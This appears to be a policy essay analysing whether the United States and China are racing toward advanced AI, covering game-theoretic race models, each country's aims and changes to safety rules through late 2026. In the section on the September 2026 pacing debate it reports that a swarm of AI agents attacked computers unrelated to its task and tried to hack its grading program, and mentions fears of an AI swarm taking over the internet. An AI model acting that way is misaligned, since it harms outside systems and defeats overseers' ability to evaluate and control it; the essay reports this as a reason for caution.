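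When states are hostile, a rival's progress threatens their security as well as their market share, so *b* is higher. If *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, joint pacing starts to beat joint racing at a hazard of 0.04 instead of 0.12, because each side benefits more when the other slows. But racing stays stable up to a hazard of 0.20, since that cutoff doesn't depend on *b*. Hostile states therefore have more to gain from pacing together, but they can also stay stuck in a race over a wider range of hazard levels. The model no longer applies if a rival's progress hurts a state more than equal progress of its own helps it.

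Secrecy is probably a bigger problem between states than between companies. A company has to release a model to earn much from it, so it loses revenue by hiding one. An intelligence service can use a secret model for years without releasing it. Governments also have to get their companies to slow down, and the formal models of AI racing assume they can.

The safety threshold is the hardest part of the two-firm case to apply to states. The firms know exactly where it is, but nobody can measure it for real AI, so two governments could sincerely agree to keep AI capabilities from outpacing safety and then quarrel about whether the latest models have done so.

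### Weighing defeat against disaster

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states directly and allow for a disaster that is far worse than losing the race. Two states each choose to pause or to race toward superintelligence. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in compute, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, when losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
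- The cost of lost control is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. It can be well above 1.
- Uncertainty determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races gets a capability boost of 0.15, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys. In the largest, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median forecasts for extinction itself are often around 5 percent. These surveys make 15 percent a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the risk.

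They distinguish four outcomes. In "preemption", the only stable result is for both states to race. In "trust", joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "safe harmony", both pause. The table uses their formulas to show how much harm a loss of control must cause for each outcome, assuming two states, the largest possible winner's advantage and low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale).

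| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, two evenly matched states will each race whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if its rival races.

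At this level of uncertainty, subversion appears only when the lead is above about 0.13, which is slightly less than the boost from racing. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 can pause and still have a 62 percent chance of beating a laggard that races. It therefore accepts the risk of defeat to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, and the laggard takes advantage of the pause by racing.

Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. For evenly matched states, cutting that advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so they have modelled luck in the race. To include the chance that superintelligence is impossible,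 the model would need another outcome, in which neither state wins.

The result also depends on the 15 percent figure. With that risk, evenly matched states could both pause only if a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, a catastrophe would have to be at least 2.9 times as bad.

A larger problem is that Roussel and colleagues argue for a moratorium, but their model makes a better case for a careful delay. When both states pause in the model, one of them still reaches superintelligence safely and collects the prize, so the frontrunner gives up little by agreeing. An open-ended ban would deny both states the prize, and the model doesn't show that either would accept one.

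### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

The strongest argument that restraint serves a state's own interest starts from premises held by people who want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then examine what else would follow from these assumptions.

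Racing to build AI that gives decisive military superiority could lead to war. Such AI would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The rival might hold back because it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It might hold back because it didn't know about the project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time for safety.

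A system that could defeat any army would also be a mortal threat to its own makers if they could not control it. It would probably have to improve very fast to outrun every rival, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign rivals, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

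Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a joint race is worth 1. They evidently mean racing alone to be worth 2 and being left behind to be worth 0, although their printed table swaps those two numbers. With these values, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough. But the threshold is this low because the example assumes that racing is nearly worthless. With the other values unchanged, a government that values racing alone at 6 and a joint race at 5 would also be in a trust dilemma, but it would need to see about a 56 percent chance that its rival will hold back.

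Another of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival could still choose to race. In this example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if the agreement left some room for cheating.

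*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, appears to take the opposite view. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for risks such as misuse, loss of control and war. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*.

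Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*. If *c* is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, here a trust dilemma. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and the cautious country has a 20 percent chance of being first. The gain is then 0.3 × 60 = 18. If acceleration brings a 15 percent chance of disaster, the two countries are in a trust dilemma if they count the disaster as a loss of more than 120.

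So despite its title, the RAND report allows for either game. It differs from Katzke and Futerman mainly in treating the prize and the danger as independent. They argue that whatever makes the prize enormous also makes the race deadly. If the cost is always a fixed fraction of the winner's advantage, *A* − *B*, the size of the prize doesn't affect whether restraint is stable. In the example, restraint is stable whenever that fraction is above 0.3. Abraham and colleagues list such a link between prize and cost among the things their model leaves out.

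The two works also mean different things by restraint. RAND's cautious countries still build AGI, and one still gets the larger prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. That removes both the prize and the fear of defeat, but a state that expects to win must give up more. It doesn't restrict ordinary commercial AI. Katzke and Futerman apply their argument only to a sudden breakthrough that overturns the military balance. If AI strengthens armies gradually, as rivals copy and adapt it, both the case for a desperate race and their case against one are weaker.

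Their argument about concentrated power has a further weakness. They count such power as a loss to the state. It would be a loss for a democracy's citizens, but a leader who expected to hold that power might count it as a gain.

Repeated choices can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose a pace each round until AGI arrives, under the threat that one breach will make both accelerate from then on. If their choices don't affect their payoffs before AGI arrives, cooperation holds as long as the cost *c* exceeds the gain from accelerating multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the round of the breach. With a gain of 18 and a cost of 12, that chance has to be below two thirds. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond, so cooperation becomes more fragile as AGI approaches, especially if detection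 is slow.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) models a game between the United States and China and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a first strike all increase instability. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

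### Leaders who do not believe the risk

In all these models, the players respond to the danger they perceive. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as equally bad for both states. Both groups propose differing beliefs as a subject for later research. Assuming that the two sides see the danger alike is a serious weakness, because a president who doesn't believe that control could be lost will not give up a lead to prevent it.

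A race can start even if only one government doubts the danger. Suppose that in the RAND example, where a government gains 18 by accelerating, one government puts the shared harm at 30 and the other at 10. The sceptical government accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried government will suffer the harm anyway, so caution would only reduce its chance of coming first, and it accelerates too. The model of Roussel and colleagues allows more restraint, because a careful winner prevents the disaster. But a state evenly matched with a racing rival would pause only if it put the harm from losing control above 8.9.

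Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence could defeat every army must also accept that an uncontrolled one would be terrible. This establishes how bad losing control would be, but not how likely it is. A leader can believe superintelligence would be that powerful and also trust engineers to control it. This combination of beliefs is the most dangerous one because it makes the prize look huge and the risk small.

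Roussel and colleagues think beliefs are moving toward restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter. Their evidence shows growing concern among researchers, the public and officials, mostly in 2023 and 2024, but it does not show how American or Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against losing the race, which is the quantity in the model.

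A worried government therefore has a reason to share what it knows about the danger, even with a rival. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on both countries having the same information about the risks and each knowing that the other has it. Evidence of a failure in the government's own models might persuade a sceptical rival more than a warning would, but it would also reveal something about how those models work.

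## Are the United States and China racing toward the same goal?

In the models of AI racing, both states want the same prize. But officials who talk about winning the AI race can mean building superintelligence first, spreading AI through the economy and selling it abroad, or strengthening the armed forces. Each goal calls for different policies, so a government's actions give some evidence of which one it is pursuing.

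| Goal | What the winner would get | What a state with this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | Possibly lasting dominance over every rival | Concentrate chips and researchers on a few secret projects and deny chips to rivals |
| Wide economic use | Higher productivity, exports and influence over technical standards | Make AI cheap, help businesses adopt it and sell it widely, perhaps even to rivals |
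| Military advantage | Better weapons, intelligence and planning | Buy AI for the armed forces and guard whatever would help an enemy |

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic contest over AI to securing oil supplies rather than building nuclear weapons. Two countries can both get richer by using AI, but only one can be first to superintelligence. States with different goals can still race if fear of each other makes them hurry.

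The first goal rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. This is the belief that once AI can do AI research, each advance speeds up the next, so a small lead keeps growing until the leader can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The paper contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the military balance. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine has to come first, but it would lose much less by coming a close second if it expected only replacement.

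Many specialists doubt that a lead would be decisive. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a set of expert interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that people who work on nuclear security find the idea of a decisive lead hard to accept. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese developers would probably follow soon after an American breakthrough. The United States similarly lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years.

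### American aims

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official call for the United States to reach AGI first. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commission cannot make policy, but the Biden administration already held similar views. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it lasting dominance. They used export controls on chips to keep China from building it first.

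The Trump administration kept the language of a race but mostly changed the goal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and opens with a race for global dominance in AI. But the administration seeks that dominance mainly by getting as many countries as possible to use American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American chips and software instead of Chinese ones. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

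Chip export policy depends on which goal a government is pursuing. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive soon and be decisive would not sell good chips to its main rival. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, and the administration let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that even Washington has not raced consistently.

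In September 2026 Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason for not slowing AI development. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would itself help with AI's dangers (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he ruled out combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

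These remarks are the best evidence that the American government is racing in the strict sense, because they present fear of losing the lead as a reason to hurry. But Trump also likened the warnings about AI to "hoaxes", in which he includes climate change. A president who does not believe AI is dangerous might refuse to slow down even if China had no AI industry.

Trump did not explain what winning would consist of. His order of 29 September made American aims harder to read by replacing the official term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has been more specific. According to Sheehan, Bessent believes that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Others in the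 administration want market share.

Military advantage is an American goal under every president, but it probably accounts for little of the speed of American AI development. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. American companies, by comparison, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

### Chinese aims

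In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then. Its later policies are mainly about using AI. According to Transformer, the words AGI and superintelligence do not appear in AI Plus, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI across industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" toward it. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI".

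Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry over decades. According to Sheehan, Xi also sees AI as helping many sectors at once, and it is now the technology China's leaders care most about. VandeHei (2026) adds in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials want AI adoption they can monitor and steer.

Chinese companies also release their models in a way that fits the economic goal. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes an effort to make models cheap, open-weight and easy to export, so that other countries depend on them. A government that expected its companies' models to become decisive weapons would be unlikely to encourage the companies to give them away. The Chinese government could still stop these releases later, when the models become more dangerous.

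A national project to build superintelligence would also need many chips in one place. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute. Osaji reports that the five-year plan gives the central government more control over where data centres go, but this falls well short of pooling chips for a single project.

State money is spread widely too. Amadori and colleagues point to a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) programme for AI and robotics, announced by the state-owned Bank of China. Because the programme finances a whole industry, including robots, it is weak evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence. The Chinese companies that do want to build AGI have far less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised about $2 billion from its investors and its stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

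China does want military AI. Its 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 the Communist Party's congress called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat systems. The security dilemma applies most directly to military AI, because each army has to plan for what the other might field. But drones, target recognition and planning software do not require superintelligence, so the two states could compete over these systems for years without either trying to build it.

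### An American story?

In his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but he finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. He adds that many of the people who promote it gain from it through investment, government contracts or lighter regulation.

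"When the chips are down" (April 2026) traces the history of the story that the United States and China are in an AI race, and one of its four authors retells much of it in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered senators' questions about a privacy scandal partly by warning that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead. When the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent comments that mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

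Politicians have adopted the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than copy European rules.

This history shows that companies profit from the story of a race, which is a reason to check their claims about China but does not make those claims false. Anthropic has used the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has used it to argue for selling more chips to China. Since they want opposing policies, they are very unlikely to have invented the story together to serve a shared interest.

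A better argument is that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence. New evidence could change that conclusion, and public statements would not reveal a secret programme.

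Chinese laboratories may be pursuing a different goal from American ones mainly because they lack the resources to pursue the same one, so it would be wrong to call China's present course restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI and ever more compute would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes their direction to limits on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. Their goal could change if those limits eased.

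### The case that China is racing too

Chinese company leaders have become much more open about their ambitions. In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's main objective. That September he told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

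Other companies have similar aims. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) found that leaders of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea".

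China's AI products and chip plans also suggest that it is interested in frontier AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only months behind the best public American models, and China would not stay this close without that interest. Huawei's accelerated chip plan could in time loosen the main limit on Chinese developers.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics draws on company statements like these to argue that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. But he also describes them as fast followers that expect American companies to solve the hard safety and security problems first, and plan to build on that work. A follower can stay a few months behind indefinitely, and keeping up requires much less compute than reaching superintelligence first. Kimi would be close to the frontier whether its developer was following American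 companies or trying to overtake them, so release dates can't show which goal it has.

Chinese and American companies may also mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Each view suits its country's resources, since China has many factories but few advanced chips and the United States has the opposite mix. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to think that a lead of a few months will be decisive. This may be why jacquesthibs finds Chinese companies convinced of AGI but not yet of superintelligence.

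The evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI is stronger than the evidence that the state is. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so Wu and Liang could hardly pursue these goals against its wishes. But letting a company pursue AGI commits the state to far less than paying for a national project. The Communist Party's thinking may also be shifting. On 16 November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, though the article did not call for slowing down. If the party takes an intelligence explosion seriously, it has a new reason to be careful, but it may also decide that it cannot let the United States have one first.

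### How belief in a race can create one

Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, an American belief that it is could make it start. In the version of the trust dilemma described earlier, joint restraint is worth 5 to each state, racing alone 3, a joint race 1 and being left behind 0. Suppose China would hold back if the United States did, but Washington thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that China will hold back. Restraint is then worth an average of 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the United States, and racing is worth 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, so the United States races. China now gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. China's behaviour then seems to confirm Washington's belief, which was false until the United States acted on it.

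In a prisoner's dilemma, a false story about a race would change nothing, because both states would race anyway. The harm from such a story therefore depends on how many leaders would prefer joint restraint.

The American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s is the best-known example of such a mistake. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles built in response, tended to give the highest estimates. Senator John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

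President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles.

The United States kept building missiles after discovering that the gap it feared did not exist, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 long-range missiles. The real gap was in America's favour, and historians commonly give this as one reason Soviet leaders secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Fear of a gap made the American programme larger and faster, though both countries had missile programmes before Sputnik and would have built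 some missiles in any case.

Rendall and colleagues liken today's lobbying by technology companies to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's estimates fit that description. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, offers a small piece of evidence. She was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025, and a Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed, but it describes the kind of pressure the warning is about.

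The comparison with the missile gap has limits. In 1958 Americans thought they were behind, while Trump says they are "leading China by a lot". The uncertainty today is mostly about China's intentions, which satellites can't show. But a Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first would probably need enormous data centres, and analysts can look for those. For now, even Huawei's campus at Horinger is far smaller than the largest American data centre.

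### Companies racing each other

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that these companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify racing one another.

Nobody has measured how much the contest between the United States and China speeds up AI development. If Chinese AI disappeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. Each has at least one American rival closer behind it than any Chinese company. Most of the money for their data centres comes from private investors and their own revenue, and would presumably keep coming.

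In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close domestic rival can matter as much as a hostile foreign one. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, which is the harm it sees in losing to a successful rival. If a company leads a Chinese rival by 0.25 and has the maximum enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.25. If it leads an American competitor by only 0.05, an enmity of 0.2 produces the same level. These numbers are illustrative, but the gaps between the leading American companies are small, so mild commercial rivalry may be enough to make them reduce safety.

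The two rivalries also reinforce each other. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Their agreement suggests that domestic competition was a large part of why no company would slow down alone. A rule binding all American companies could remove that pressure, but only the government can impose one, and Trump refused, citing China. Rivalry with China may therefore speed up AI development more by keeping the government from stopping the race among American companies than by pushing those companies directly.

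American companies may also set the pace for Chinese ones. If Chorzempa is right that Chinese laboratories are fast followers, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. They would still close part of the gap. How long the slowdown lasted would depend on whether they could advance the frontier themselves, which would be difficult with their present supply of chips.

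## Has rivalry weakened safety rules in the United States and China?

Trump cited China when he refused to slow American AI companies down. To see how often rivalry has led either country to give up a safety rule, we can compare what tests each requires before a company releases a model, what changed in 2025 and 2026, and whether decision-makers gave the rival as their reason. The United States dropped its main compulsory federal rule on frontier models in 2025 and brought back voluntary testing in 2026. China has kept its compulsory tests, but they mostly check for forbidden content.

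### Federal rules in the United States

No US federal law requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it. The closest rule was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training the largest models had to notify the government and share their safety test results, but they did not need its approval to release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

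President Donald Trump gave American leadership as a reason for revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri quotes the White House's complaint that Biden's "onerous" requirements threatened the country's technological lead. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

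Under the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government would do more safety work itself while asking less of companies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policies, lists proposals to remove regulations and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. It also lists support for national security assessments, biosecurity and interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

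In June 2026 Trump moved partway back toward government testing with an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Companies can decline, and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration has since settled the details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

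*美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese military news site, describes the bargaining behind the new US executive order on AI. An earlier draft allowed 90 days to review models' hacking ability, some people in the industry pressed for 14, and the White House settled on 30. Agencies had 60 days to write a secret test for deciding which models the review applies to. The article gives several motives for the order: new models could find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, about 70 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and the administration wanted to keep development steady for competition with other powers, a motive that a Chinese military outlet has its own reasons to stress.

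A 30-day review would set the United States back less than it may seem. If a developer keeps training its next model during each review, its whole release schedule moves back by 30 days only once. In Raschka's ranking, the best open Chinese model was 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December, so a 30-day shift would leave a lead of about 63 days. A 90-day review would leave almost none. But this lead measures only public releases. The developer and the security agencies would have the new model throughout the review, so the delay would reduce sales more than national power.

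### The effort to override state laws

Since the federal government requires so little, the strictest American rules come from the states. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Neither state requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

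Companies and the administration have tried to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter federal policy. In their comments on the Action Plan, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

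Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but in December 2025 he used one to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws he considered too burdensome. In the order, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy and said American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it.

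The Senate vote is evidence that fear of China does not defeat every safety rule. Nearly every senator rejected the ban, including many who describe AI as a race with China. Some cared more about protecting their states' powers than about the race, and others cared more about protecting children or musicians from AI.

### The pacing debate of September 2026

By September 2026 many people who build frontier AI wanted to slow down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed an open statement supporting a coordinated slowdown (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI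 and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

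His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

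Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei was not asking for a halt. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, and he still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other leading companies responded within hours: Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, Altman endorsed it that afternoon, and Hassabis called its direction correct that evening. Musk had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

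Rivalry with China limits the plan even in Amodei's own account. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Most estimates put the American lead in models at three to nine months, so democracies acting alone could not gain that much time without losing the lead. Chinese companies would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because they had less to copy. This helps explain why Amodei wants both talks with China and continued limits on chip exports.

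Some critics doubted that the companies meant what they said. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeal was either an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own benefit, or an election stunt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, and blames a race for market share and investors' money. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning that race.

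Sacks's challenge leaves out why a coordinated slowdown is attractive. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals without making the rivals more careful. But companies could take some of Amodei's steps alone, as Anthropic did when it invited evaluators in, so the challenge is a fair test of how much they will do before the government forces everyone to act.

Trump answered on 13 September, accepting that AI needed some regulation but not saying what kind, according to the Associated Press. He blamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen". When he met Xi at the White House later that month, the two presidents agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation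 and competition* (2026). His stated reason is the most direct evidence that rivalry has kept a safety rule from being adopted. His comment about "things that won't happen" suggests that disbelief in the danger was a second cause.

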